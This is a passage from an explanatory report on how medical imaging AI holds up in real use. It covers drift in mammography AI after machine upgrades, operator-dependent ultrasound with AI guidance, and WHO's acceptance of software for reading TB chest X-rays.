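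Mixing images from before and after an upgrade lowers the AUC slightly. If half the women in the example had their mammograms before the upward shift and half after it, the AUC for the whole group would be 0.94 instead of 0.95. The Scottish AUC of 0.95 came from a mix of images taken before and after an upgrade.

Staff soon notice an upward shift because the clinics fill with healthy women. A downward shift is more dangerous for rule-out. With 80 cancers among 10,000 women, the number missed would rise from 20 to 37, while the fall in recalls would look like an improvement.

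### The same software on three makes of machine

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran ProFound AI, a commercial system that scores each examination from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from six screening sites in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. They chose the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all the machines together and then for each machine model separately.

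| Machine | Flagged, shared threshold | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Flagged, own threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 90.5% | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 90.5% | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 65.7% | 8.4% | 77.1% |

The women were similar across the machines, and after adjusting for age, breast density and family history, the Philips scores were still about ten points below the others. The software missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machine. It flagged 5.0% of the women there, close to the 3.7% that radiologists recalled, so someone monitoring only how many women it flagged would have thought it worked best on that machine.

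A likely cause is the mix of machines in the training data. An executive at the supplier told the researchers that the images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. Blum and colleagues also mention image quality and processing as possible reasons.

Even with a threshold chosen for the Philips machine, the software missed 8 of the 35 cancers on it, and Blum and colleagues suggest that programmes may have to stop using AI on some devices. The evidence for that is thin, because with only 35 cancers the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 60% to 90%. Their method also set a stricter threshold for the Philips machine relative to its scores, so the software flagged fewer women on it than on the other two machines. A lower threshold would probably have caught more cancers but caused more false alarms. However, they chose and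 tested the thresholds on the same women, which tends to overstate performance.

### Setting the threshold locally

Local thresholds are the most direct remedy, and tuberculosis programmes rely on them too. A trial run of Google's mammography system in London shows how a screening service might set its own threshold without waiting for diagnoses. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested the system on stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five English screening services. Even in that test, the recall rate was 6.3% on an older Hologic model and 10.9% on the Selenia Dimensions, the model used in Grampian.

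The software then ran at 12 London sites, where it read 9,266 new examinations in the background without affecting anyone's care. Its thresholds came from images taken around 2016, and the trial began in late 2023. After about two weeks, the software was flagging 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The AUC was 0.98, the same as on the stored images.

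The team raised the thresholds, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. In the following weeks, the software's recall rate was 6.7% at the first service, which met the target, and 10.0% at the second, still more than five points above the human rate of 4.7%. Kelly and colleagues attributed the original mismatch only partly to new machines. Human readers' specificity had also risen since 2016, and the mix of cases had changed.

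Adjusting a threshold to a target recall rate is quick, but it doesn't show how many cancers the software finds at the new setting. It also can't fix scores that poorly separate women with cancer from healthy women. If a machine blurs the signs of small tumours so that women who have them score much like healthy women, every threshold will either miss many of the tumours or recall many healthy women.

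### Making the images or scores alike

Another approach, called harmonisation, is to remove the differences between machines before applying the threshold. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes how Transpara, a commercial mammography system, first adjusts the brightness values of each image to remove variation between manufacturers. This can correct a difference in brightness, but it can't restore detail that a detector never recorded or that the machine's processing removed.

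The scores can be easier to correct than the images. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that matches the distribution of scores on a new machine to the distribution on the old one. An examination that scores higher than 95% of those on the new machine receives the score that was higher than 95% of those on the old machine. The old threshold then flags about the same share of women as before. The method needs no diagnoses, and about 250 examinations from the new machine were enough.

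The correction worked well on the machine that needed it most, the Italian-made IMS Giotto, where sensitivity plus specificity rose from about 130% to 165%, out of a possible 200%. On Siemens and GE machines the sum hardly changed, but the correction restored the intended balance between the two measures. After a simulated upgrade that sharpened the images, the scores soon returned to the right range.

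The method's weakness is that it assumes the women on both machines are alike. Suppose the new machine is in a clinic where twice as many women have cancer. More of them should have high scores, but matching the distributions would lower the scores until only the usual share exceeded the threshold. Some of the additional cancers would then count as normal. Without diagnoses, the method cannot tell a change in the machine from a change in the patients. It also keeps the women on each machine in the same order, so it cannot correct a poor ranking.

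Developers can also retrain the software on images from the new machine. Training on new images alone can make a network less accurate on the old ones, so the method in *Dynamic memory to alleviate catastrophic forgetting in continual learning with medical imaging* keeps a varied store of past images and trains on both. Adding images from other scanners improved the network's accuracy on individual scanners. But retraining produces a new version of the software, which a hospital would have to validate again.

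### Freezing the versions

The Aberdeen researchers next used Mia in a working clinic, and this time they allowed no changes to the mammography machines during the study. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, called GEMINI, which ran from February to October 2023. Two people read every mammogram as usual, without seeing Mia's result. If they decided not to recall a woman whom Mia had flagged, two or three senior readers reviewed her images.

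Those senior readers reviewed 1,345 examinations, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers beyond the 106 found by the usual reading. They dismissed the other 1,290 flags, just over half because the area looked the same on the woman's earlier mammograms, which Mia does not use. GEMINI is therefore good evidence for using Mia as an extra reader, but much weaker evidence for letting Mia read alone, because a person had to reject 96% of the flags Mia added.

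The study also simulated ways to reduce the readers' workload. In the main simulation, Mia replaced the second reader whenever Mia and the first reader agreed that a woman did not need recall, and the senior readers still reviewed the additional cases Mia flagged. A human would still have read every examination, but this would have cut the number of human readings by up to 31% while detecting about one more cancer per 1,000 women.

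Freezing the machines kept conditions stable during the study but couldn't undo earlier changes. By 2023 the machines were running version 1.10 of their software, and Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia before the study started. Time constraints and governance rules prevented this, so the team used thresholds based on the older images. Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier test. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the increase was due to chance or the machines' new software. Mia had also changed, from version 2 to version 3, so the comparison can't show what caused the increase. The difference was small, but recalibration was impractical even for the team that had discovered the problem, so an ordinary screening unit will probably struggle with it too.

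A trial can keep its machines unchanged for seven months, but a hospital can't do so indefinitely because machines wear out and manufacturers issue updates. Mackenzie and colleagues followed 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024 and found between two and six software versions in use at any one time. Release notes didn't always list every change, and hospitals sometimes couldn't reverse an upgrade. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* notes that AI suppliers also update their products regularly. A hospital can record the versions of the machine's software and the AI with every result, and test again when either changes.

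In GEMINI, Mia assessed the mammograms of 10,889 of the 17,421 women who attended, or 63%. An unexpected computer timeout kept the mammograms of 4,992 women from reaching Mia, and its exclusion rules ruled out another 1,260 examinations. A rule-out programme would need radiologists to read the mammograms that Mia did not assess.

### Testing again and again

If machines, patients and software keep changing, passing one external test can only show that a system worked under the conditions of that test. Hospitals would have to repeat the validation locally, on a schedule and after every relevant change, and how well this works would depend on what they measure.

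Recall is easy to monitor. If the rate jumps from 10% to 30%, the software will flag about 60 of the next 200 women instead of 20, and a busy unit will see that within days. But the unit can learn almost nothing about missed cancers from its recall rate. Suppose 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, and a new machine makes tumours harder to detect without affecting the scores of healthy women. If sensitivity falls from 75% to 53%, as in the downward shift above, the overall recall rate will fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody would notice such a small change, given that the first human reader's monthly rate in Grampian varied by about three points before the upgrade.

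Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity directly to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group of interest. Their whole London trial had 73 cancers. They estimate that reaching the required number would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the rate their services detected cancer, about 8 per 1,000 women, it would take about 19,000 to 25,000.

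Grampian's readers found 450 cancers in three years on five machines, or about 30 per machine per year. Checking one machine to that standard would take five to seven years. Pooling machines that run the same software would shorten this to about a year, if they behave alike. Counting interval cancers takes even longer because UK women are screened every three years, and GEMINI's count is not yet known. Some of the software versions that Mackenzie and colleagues recorded were in use for only one or two years, so a hospital could easily replace a version before anyone knew how many cancers the AI had missed on it.

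Having radiologists read a sample of the cleared examinations doesn't solve the problem. After recalibration, Mia would have cleared 39,548 women in the Scottish test, including 26 whose cancers the readers had found. A random sample of 1,000 cleared women would contain, on average, fewer than one of those cancers.

Hospitals can run some checks on an upgrade without waiting for new cancers to be diagnosed. De Vries and colleagues suggest scanning realistic artificial breasts before and after the upgrade and comparing the AI's output. This would catch a general shift in scores, provided the artificial breast responds to the machine's processing as real tissue does. Hospitals could also keep the unprocessed data from past examinations, including those of women with known cancers, and run it through both the old and the new processing. This would test a processing upgrade on images of real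 tumours within days. It would not work for a new detector or a change of dose, because these alter the unprocessed data, and Mackenzie and colleagues note that few hospitals store unprocessed images.

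## Ultrasound and the person who takes the image

A hospital can look up which software version a mammography machine was running on a given day, but it rarely has a record of how the technologist angled the equipment or how hard they pressed, although these also affect the image. AI software can analyze only what the technologist captured, so its accuracy in use also depends on the technologist.

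Ultrasound is the clearest case of an image that depends on the person who takes it. The probe sends pulses of sound into the body, and the machine turns the echoes into a picture of one thin slice of tissue beneath the probe. The sonographer (the technologist in ultrasound) chooses the slice by sliding and tilting the probe. Pressing harder flattens soft tissue and can squeeze a vein shut. The picture also depends on timing, because hearts beat, lungs fill and fetuses roll over.

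An ultrasound slice taken in slightly the wrong place can look like a real difference in the patient. Suppose a fetal head is a sphere 60 mm across, roughly its width at 24 weeks. A slice 10 mm from the center shows a circle 2 × √(30² − 10²), or 56.6 mm, across. The head widens by about 3 mm a week at that stage, so the fetus would seem about a week younger than it is. Sonographers avoid this by looking for landmarks in the brain that appear together only in the right slice. Software could measure the wrong slice perfectly and still get the age wrong.

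In *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Huh and Park (2026) reviewed 31 studies on AI guidance, quality checks and online teaching for bedside ultrasound. They argue that beginners more often fail to get a clear image than misread a good one.

### Dating a pregnancy from blind sweeps

Doctors need to know how far along a pregnancy is to time tests, vaccines and delivery. Sonographers usually estimate this by measuring the fetus's head, abdomen and thigh bone. In a blind sweep, the operator instead moves the probe across the woman's abdomen along set paths, and software estimates the fetus's age from the video. The operator doesn't have to look for a particular cross-section because each sweep passes through many.

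A team at the University of North Carolina (UNC) developed such a model with 4,695 pregnant volunteers in North Carolina and Zambia. Certified sonographers made most of the sweeps, but for a test group of 249 Zambian women, nurse midwives with no ultrasound training made them with a cheap handheld probe. The model's average error in that group was 4.9 days, compared with 5.4 days for sonographers measuring the fetus in the usual way, a difference that could be due to chance. In the main test, which used sonographers' sweeps, the model's error was 3.9 days. The midwives may not have caused the extra day of error, since the two groups of women differed and the true gestational age was less certain in Zambia, where women have their first scan later. Teeranan Pokaprakarn, the first author, claimed only "accuracy similar to that of trained sonographers" in the published paper, as quoted by Radiology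 Business.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age*, Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues (2024) then built the model into a handheld device and tested it on 400 new women in Lusaka and Chapel Hill. A sonographer first established each pregnancy's true age with a scan before 14 weeks. The women returned on randomly chosen dates, when a novice with one day of training used the device and a sonographer measured the fetus on a high-end machine. Neither knew the true age or the other's result.

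| Weeks of pregnancy | Women | Average error, novice with AI | Average error, sonographer | Within 7 days, novice with AI | Within 7 days, sonographer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–27 | 399 | 3.2 days | 3.0 days | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| 28–36 | 359 | 6.1 days | 7.1 days | 64.4% | 57.1% |
| 37–40 | 175 | 11.5 days | 9.1 days | 28.0% | 46.3% |

The main comparison was at 14 to 27 weeks. The team had decided in advance to count the methods as equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average error lay within two days either way. The interval was −0.14 to 0.45 days, well within that range. Errors grew later in pregnancy, when healthy fetuses of the same age vary more in size, and Stringer and colleagues advise against using the tool at term. Among women with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, the novices' average error was 0.7 days larger than the sonographers'. This suggests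 that novices find larger women somewhat harder to scan, but the gap is too small to matter much for dating a pregnancy.

Many clinics in poorer countries have no sonographer, so they date pregnancies by the woman's last period or the height of her womb. In this study those methods were off by more than seven days on average, and the tool would more than halve that error.

The device made novices repeat any sweep that fell below a quality threshold. It failed to produce an estimate for one woman in the main comparison, and the analysis left her out. Excluding one woman in 400 hardly affects the average, but that failure rate was measured after repeats, so it doesn't show how many sweeps were poor at the first attempt.

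The larger gap is that the novices could not have noticed a second fetus or a placenta lying across the cervix, because the device did not show them live images. This was reasonable in the study because every woman had already had an early scan from a sonographer, and the team excluded twins, known major fetal anomalies and women with a BMI of 40 or more. A woman who first visits a clinic at 23 weeks has had no such scan. Stringer says in UNC's *AI-enabled ultrasound revolutionizes gestational age estimation in low-resource settings* (2024) that the technology is "bringing expert-level diagnostics" to regions without them. That claim is too broad, since the novices matched experts on only one measurement.

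Blind sweeps can also be used to detect other findings. *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* describes a model that also detects when a fetus is not lying head down. Its AUC was 0.977 against a sonographer's assessment, and was about the same whether sonographers or novices made the sweeps. Each additional condition would need a similar test.

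Both studies took place in the United States and Zambia. According to AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age*, a Google team has since reported accuracy no worse than that of standard estimates, again with novices in the United States and Africa. But *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings* cites a review of AI pregnancy dating in which only one of 17 studies came from a low- or middle-income country. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system for gestational age* describes a broader planned test, in which midwives will use a different commercial system with 969 women at 13 health facilities in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa.

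### Guiding the operator's hand

Blind sweeps suit tasks that need only a rough pass over the whole abdomen. Heart scans need specific views, so developers have built software that identifies the probe's current view and guides the operator in moving the probe.

In *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms*, Narang, Bae and colleagues (2021) tested software that guides users in taking heart ultrasound images. Eight nurses who had never used ultrasound each scanned about 30 patients, 240 in total, trying to obtain ten standard views. Experts then judged whether the images were good enough to assess. Cardiovascular Business reports that in 98.8% of patients the images were adequate for judging the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and for detecting fluid around the heart. They were adequate for judging the size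 of the right ventricle in 92.5% of patients and inadequate in the other 18.

The test covered only those four judgements. A full heart scan also includes checks for leaking or narrowed valves, among other things, and Narang and colleagues wrote that they did not build the software "to replace sonographers who provide expert imaging". Since every nurse had the software, the study also can't show how much it helped. *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning* (Kumar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) used a better design for measuring that. It gave 38 hospital doctors untrained in heart ultrasound a portable device for two weeks, and randomly assigned half of them to have the guidance. Huh and Park conclude from randomised trials of this sort that guidance makes beginners faster, improves their images, or both.

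The choice of participants can make AI guidance look better than it is. In *Artificial intelligence guided nonexpert echocardiogram*, ten novices made 887 scans of 789 young, healthy adults, who are easier to scan than most people with a suspected heart problem.

*Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues, 2025) studied more realistic patients, 176 people with shortness of breath at four sites, with an average age of 63 and an average BMI of 31. An operator scanned each patient's lungs with AI guidance, and an expert scanned the same patient without it. A panel of five blinded experts rated 173 of the 176 guided scans (98.3%) good enough for diagnosis. The percentage for the experts' unguided scans was not significantly different.

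Four of the study's 21 "nonexpert" operators were physicians with earlier experience of lung ultrasound, according to its supplement, and they made 38 of the scans. The other 17 included nurses, medical assistants and a pharmacy technician. The physicians' experience probably doesn't change the result much, because even if all three inadequate scans came from the other 17 operators, 135 of their 138 scans (97.8%) were adequate. But each of those 17 had two and a half hours of supervised practice and had to complete full examinations on three people before the study began. Baloescu and colleagues acknowledge that they may not resemble average novices.

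The software also let operators save the best clip so far if they couldn't get a good image of one area of the lung within 60 seconds. That is a sensible design for a study, because the panel still has a clip to judge when a patient is difficult to image.

A readable scan can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. Confirming fluid in the lungs from heart failure can require an invasive heart test. EBSCO's *How Smart Tech is Breathing New Life into Point-of-Care Lung Ultrasounds* notes that this test would not have been practical here, so the panel's opinion was used instead. In most of the guided-scanning studies, the final reading is also left to an expert. A hospital that wanted no expert to take or read the scans would need software to read the novices' images too, and an image that is good enough for a cardiologist may not be good enough for an algorithm. Huh and Park warn that models trained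 on experts' images may not work as well on beginners' images unless the training data include some.

### Positioning in mammography and chest X-rays

Technologists have less freedom in mammography and radiography than in ultrasound, but some errors remain. To take a mammogram, the technologist pulls the breast forward over the detector and flattens it with a plate. Tissue near the ribs or high in the armpit can be left out of the image, a skin fold can hide tissue, and slight movement can blur it. For a chest X-ray, the patient should face the detector squarely and hold a deep breath. If the breath is shallow, the blood vessels at the base of the lungs crowd together and can look like pneumonia. If the patient is turned, one lung looks darker than the other.

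Technologists review their images and repeat the poor ones, which exposes the woman to more radiation. The radiologist provides a further check and can ask for another picture if too little of the breast is visible. Rule-out would remove that check from every examination the software clears. A tumour outside the frame may leave nothing in the image to raise the software's score, so the software would probably clear the woman unless it also assessed whether the image was complete.

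Comparing software with radiologists on the same mammograms doesn't expose this problem. The Grampian test of Mia counted only cancers that readers had found, so it didn't penalise Mia or the readers for a tumour that the technologist left out of the image. The tumour might emerge later as an interval cancer, but it would then be hard to tell whether the cause was the positioning, the reading or the tumour's fast growth.

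The ultrasound studies can't show how much positioning affects software for mammograms or X-rays, because the task is too different. Retakes would allow a direct measurement. When a technologist repeats an exposure, the two images come from the same patient and machine, minutes apart, and differ mainly in position. Running the software on both would show how often a poor image changes its result. Hospitals would have to keep the rejected images and record why the technologist rejected them.

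### Patients with unusable images

Suppose 1,000 people with a disease are scanned, and 100 of them have images too poor for the software to assess. The software finds the disease in 855 of the other 900, a sensitivity of 95%. A study that excludes the poor images will report 95%, which is correct for the images the software read. But if nobody follows up the 100 people with poor images, the programme finds only 855 of the 1,000, or 85.5%. It misses 145 people instead of the 50 expected from the reported sensitivity, and 100 of those 145 never had a result from the software.

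What the hospital does with those 100 people therefore matters more than a small improvement in the software.

| What happens after an unusable image | Found, of 1,000 | Sensitivity of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows it up | 855 | 85.5% |
| A radiologist reads it or orders a repeat, and finds 90% of the disease | 945 | 94.5% |
| The person goes straight to further tests, which find all the disease | 955 | 95.5% |

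The programme's sensitivity is *s*(1 − *r*) + *fr*, where *r* is the share of diseased patients whose images are unusable, *f* is the share of those patients that follow-up detects, and *s* is the software's sensitivity on the rest.

An overall rejection rate can hide a higher rate among ill people, because illness can make people hard to scan. A breathless patient, for example, may be unable to lie flat or hold a breath. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people are ill, and the images are unusable for 10% of the ill but only 3% of the healthy. Then 50 ill and 285 healthy people have unusable images, or 3.4% of everyone. That overall rate would sound reassuring in a study, although one in ten ill people had no result. Sending everyone with an unusable image for further tests would find those 50 people, but would also mean testing 285 healthy people.

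For example, the heart MRI model from Beijing had a sensitivity of 94.6% on consecutive patients, but that figure left out the 39 who had no usable scan. If they were as likely to be ill as the rest, about 33 of them had abnormal hearts. Counting those 33 as missed lowers the sensitivity to about 91%. This assumes that nobody would have followed up these patients, which is unlikely in a hospital with cardiologists but possible in a service designed to run without them.

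### Recording the operator and the failures

A study meant to justify removing the reader should include everyone who came for a scan in its main result, even those with no usable image. If the true diagnosis of those patients is unknown, researchers can at least assume that the software missed the disease in every one who might have it, and check whether the result is still acceptable. They should also report what happened to these patients afterwards, because promptly repeating the scan is much safer than sending a letter that reports a normal result.

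The record for each scan should identify who took it, their training and how many such scans they had done before. One very good or very poor operator can dominate the results of a small study, and Baloescu and colleagues' operators made anywhere from 2 to 19 scans each. The section on the EDITH trial explains how grouping scans by operator affects the size of a study. The operators also need to resemble the people who will later do the job. If a hospital plans to use newly trained staff, results from experienced sonographers will be a poor guide to how many scans will fail.

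Researchers should save the images from every attempt, including the final one, and record why any attempt failed. Huh and Park recommend that experts review a sample of scans without seeing the software's result and classify each disagreement as a failure to capture the image or a failure to interpret it. This shows whether the technologist needs more training or the algorithm needs improving.

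## Tuberculosis screening without a human reader

The World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted software in place of human readers for one task, finding tuberculosis (TB) on chest X-rays. TB is a bacterial disease that mostly attacks the lungs. Drugs can cure it, but WHO (2021) estimated that health services failed to diagnose or report 2.9 million of the 10 million people who fell ill in 2019.

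WHO's guideline of that year recommends that "computer-aided detection software programmes may be used in place of human readers" to interpret digital chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over in populations where it advises TB screening. The recommendation covers both screening, which mostly means looking for TB in people who haven't sought care, and triage, which means sorting people who come to a clinic with symptoms. It is conditional, so countries don't have to follow it, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

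In a draft specification for manufacturers, WHO (2024) explains that the software replaces the radiologist's decision, while a radiographer still takes each X-ray and checks that its quality is adequate. Nobody has to examine the image for signs of disease.

### The evidence behind the recommendation

WHO's panel reviewed three independent evaluations of CAD4TB, Lunit INSIGHT CXR and qXR, the only products with European certification by January 2020. WHO required that developers have no access to the test X-rays, and the panel members didn't know which product was which.

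For each product, the evaluators chose the threshold at which the software detected about 90% of people with laboratory-confirmed TB. They then measured specificity and compared the software with human readers in the same studies.

| Use and reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, software | 90–92% | 23–66% |
| Screening, human readers | 82–93% | 14–63% |
| Triage, software | 90–91% | 25–79% |
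| Triage, human readers | 89–96% | 36–63% |

The panel concluded that software and humans differed little. Its minimum targets for a screening test, set in 2014, were 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Neither the software nor the human readers reached 70% specificity in any of the screening evaluations. WHO published new targets in 2025.

The software's steady 90% sensitivity is less impressive than it looks because the evaluators chose the thresholds to produce it, as Zech and colleagues did with their pneumonia network. In its draft, WHO doubts that clinics will match this figure. It expects thresholds to drift in real use, calls the sensitivity at a threshold fixed beforehand "unclear", and uses a range of 60% to 90% in its calculations.

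Overlapping ranges also give only a rough comparison of two readers. The panel couldn't pool the results, so the table doesn't show how often the software beat the humans on the same patients. The panel suspected that the comparison was unfair to the software, because in many places X-rays are read by general practitioners with no radiology training, who may be less skilled than the readers in the evaluations.

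Zhi Zhen Qin of the Stop TB Partnership, who helped review the software evidence for WHO, led a more direct comparison, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. Her team compared five products with radiologists on X-rays from a large group of people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, using a molecular test for the bacterium's DNA in sputum (coughed-up mucus) as the reference standard. All five outperformed the radiologists, but they did worse in older people and in people who had had TB before. The study is strong evidence about Dhaka, but it can't show which threshold would suit another city. Geric, Qin and colleagues (2023) later reviewed the wider evidence in *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* and concluded that such software can be highly sensitive both in clinics and in population screening.

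### Six products, and what a new one must show

WHO (2025) kept the recommendation, still conditional, in a guideline on TB and other illnesses, although the software versions that the panel reviewed are no longer current. In June 2025 WHO approved six products, after the Geneva foundation FIND tested the candidates on its own validation platform. According to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), the approval still excludes children under 15, and anyone who screens positive should have a confirmatory test before treatment. The six include CAD4TB and Genki, according to the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI, 2026), a charity that negotiates prices for health products.

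The 2024 draft sets out what a manufacturer should prove before its product replaces a reader. The study needs a laboratory test as its reference standard, because agreement with radiologists is not enough. The X-rays must come from at least two of WHO's world regions and from patients whose images were not used to train the product. The comparison panel must have at least three radiologists. Manufacturers should also include enough people with HIV, previous TB and other relevant conditions to report accuracy for each group.

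WHO doesn't require a prospective trial, and it discusses a non-inferiority margin of 10 to 20 percentage points. If radiologists detected 90% of TB cases, a product that detected a little over 80% could in principle meet a 10-point margin. It would miss nearly 100 more people in every 1,000 with the disease than the radiologists would.

The draft's recommended study sizes rest on inconsistent assumptions. For a study of stored X-rays from known patients, the draft recommends at least 760 people with TB, which is enough if miscalibration leaves the software five percentage points less sensitive than humans. The draft describes that loss as the more realistic case. For a screening study in which 2% of participants have TB, it recommends more than 15,350 people, or about 307 with the disease, but this assumes a loss of only one point. With a five-point loss, the draft's table gives 41,900 people.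 These sizes are also for a single group, so a study that had to prove the software's accuracy separately in people with HIV would need to be larger.

### A threshold for each population

WHO's panel found that accuracy varied substantially between settings, even with the same product and threshold. WHO therefore calls local calibration essential in its guideline. A change of patients can shift the scores, and so can a change of X-ray machine, as happened with mammograms in Grampian.

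*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) describes several groups in which software performs differently. People who have had TB before may score high without being ill again. People with HIV and older people can have TB that looks unusual on an X-ray, which affects the software's sensitivity. A single threshold may therefore send too many people from one group for tests and miss too many cases in another.

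Earlier TB is the harder problem because the confirmatory test is also less reliable in people who have had the disease. The molecular test can detect DNA from an infection that drugs have already cured, a problem WHO warns about in people who had TB in the past five years. A scarred lung could cause a false alarm on the X-ray, and the sputum test could then appear to confirm it. Raising the threshold for everyone with a history of TB would reduce these errors but would also miss some people whose disease had returned.

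The published figures on HIV are more encouraging. *Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a 2025 review, describes a study of 2,370 adults with symptoms in Karachi, nearly all HIV-negative. CAD4TB and qXR both had a sensitivity of 93%, with specificities of 69% and 75% respectively. In a later study of 1,392 adults with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa, 48% of whom had HIV, a newer version of CAD4TB had a specificity of 68% at a sensitivity of 90%. So the software can work about as well where HIV is common. But the later study measured specificity at the threshold that gave 90% sensitivity in its own patients, so it doesn't show how a threshold set in Karachi would have performed.

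To calibrate the software, a programme first decides what sensitivity it wants and how many sputum tests it can afford. Staff then X-ray a sample of local people, run the software on the images and test the same people's sputum. WHO supplies a protocol for collecting the data and an online tool that calculates sensitivity and specificity at each threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clinic patients have TB. At a threshold of 40, the software might flag 95 of them for sputum tests, along with 450 people without TB. At 60, it might flag 90 with TB and 290 without. A clinic that could afford only 400 tests per 1,000 patients would have to choose 60.

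Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 138 people with TB, so it is easier where TB is common. In a clinic where 15% of patients have it, staff would need to test about 920 people. In a community where 1% have it, they would need to test about 13,800, including everyone whose X-ray looked normal, which few programmes could afford. A community programme can't safely reuse the clinic's threshold, because screening finds TB at an earlier stage, and WHO notes that the same sensitivity may then require a different threshold. Scott et al. (2025) write that the right way to set thresholds for community screening "remains unclarified".

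WHO advises programmes to keep comparing the software's results with human readings and laboratory results after calibration, and to track the share of X-rays it classifies as abnormal. Nguyen and colleagues add that programmes should check accuracy again after any substantial update. To find missed cases, a programme would also have to test some of the people whose X-rays the software classified as normal.

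TB programmes have one advantage over breast screening, because a sputum test can show within days, rather than years, whether the software was wrong.

### Why WHO could accept it

The task was narrow, which helped. The software only has to identify people who might have TB, and a laboratory can check the result. Everyone it flags should have that check before starting treatment, so a false alarm usually leads to a sputum test and some worry rather than months of unnecessary drugs.

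A person with TB whose X-ray the software classifies as normal is not sent for a sputum test, and may go home and infect others. These misses are tolerable because the available alternatives also miss people, often more of them. CHAI reports that some places have as few as one radiologist per million people. Where nobody can read an X-ray, a programme may have to rely on asking people whether they have a cough, fever, night sweats or weight loss.

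WHO's figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have TB.

| Screening method | People with TB flagged, of 100 | Healthy people flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about symptoms | 71 | 3,564 |
| X-ray read by software | 90–92 | 3,366–7,623 |
| X-ray read by humans in the same evaluations | 82–93 | 3,663–8,514 |
| X-ray in 22 other studies, any abnormality counted | 94 | 1,089 |

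At its highest specificity, the software would find about 20 more people with TB than a symptom check and require slightly fewer sputum tests. At its lowest, it would send more than three-quarters of healthy people for a sputum test, and the X-ray would hardly be worth taking. The software's usefulness therefore depends heavily on where the programme is and how well it has set the threshold.

The last row complicates the claim that humans are poor readers. Chest X-rays had a pooled specificity of 89% in those 22 studies, which presumably used mostly human readers, compared with 14–63% for the human readers in the software evaluations. The populations probably differed. Many surveys test sputum only in people who have symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. If the software evaluations drew on such people, their "healthy" group would have had lungs that looked unusually suspicious on X-ray, which would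 have made the task harder for both humans and software. The comparison between them could still be fair, but these evaluations don't show that radiologists wrongly flag at least a third of healthy people wherever they work.

How precise the evidence has to be also depends on the alternative to the software. Suppose a study shows only that the software's sensitivity is between 75% and 95%. A programme that would otherwise rely on a symptom check with a sensitivity of 71% can be fairly confident that the software will find more TB. A hospital whose radiologists catch 93% can't tell from the same study whether the software would be slightly better or much worse. Low-certainty evidence can therefore reasonably persuade the programme to use the software without persuading the hospital.

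CHAI and the health agency Unitaid have negotiated unlimited use of the software from two suppliers for $2,500 to $2,850 a year per X-ray unit. If a unit screens 10,000 people a year, that is less than 30 cents each, so the sputum tests are likely to cost far more than the software. The TB review describes an analysis from Karachi in which software triage cut costs by 19–37% compared with laboratory testing. Savings elsewhere will depend on local prices and how many people the software flags.

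There is much less evidence about patient outcomes. Nguyen and colleagues found little on whether software reading leads to more cures or longer lives. A programme could find more TB and still help few people if sputum results arrive late or the clinic runs out of drugs.

### Other diseases on the same X-ray

A chest X-ray also shows the heart, ribs and large blood vessels. A radiologist looking for TB may notice a lung tumour or an enlarged heart that suggests heart failure. WHO's panel listed the software's inability to detect other lung diseases as a drawback. In 2021, the panel had no data on how well such products could tell one disease from another.

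Defenders reply that where there is no radiologist, tumours would be missed anyway. This is a good answer where the only alternative to software is no reading at all, because the TB check leaves a person with cancer no worse off. But it holds only if staff explain what the result means. If they say the X-ray was "normal" rather than that it showed no sign of TB, the patient may ignore a worsening cough for months instead of coming back.

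The danger also depends on why the person had an X-ray. Under WHO's definition of triage, patients with a negative TB result are investigated further for other illnesses, so a patient with heart failure should still see someone about their breathlessness. In community screening, a negative result normally ends the visit.

A screening programme also needs a plan for people with an abnormal X-ray and a negative sputum test. Software may flag a tumour because it looks somewhat like TB, and the laboratory will then correctly find no TB bacteria. If the programme does no further tests, it will send that person home with the tumour undiagnosed. WHO suggests that people whose X-rays look like TB but who have no diagnosis may need screening again, but a repeat TB check could also miss the cancer. Referring them to a doctor would be safer where one is available.

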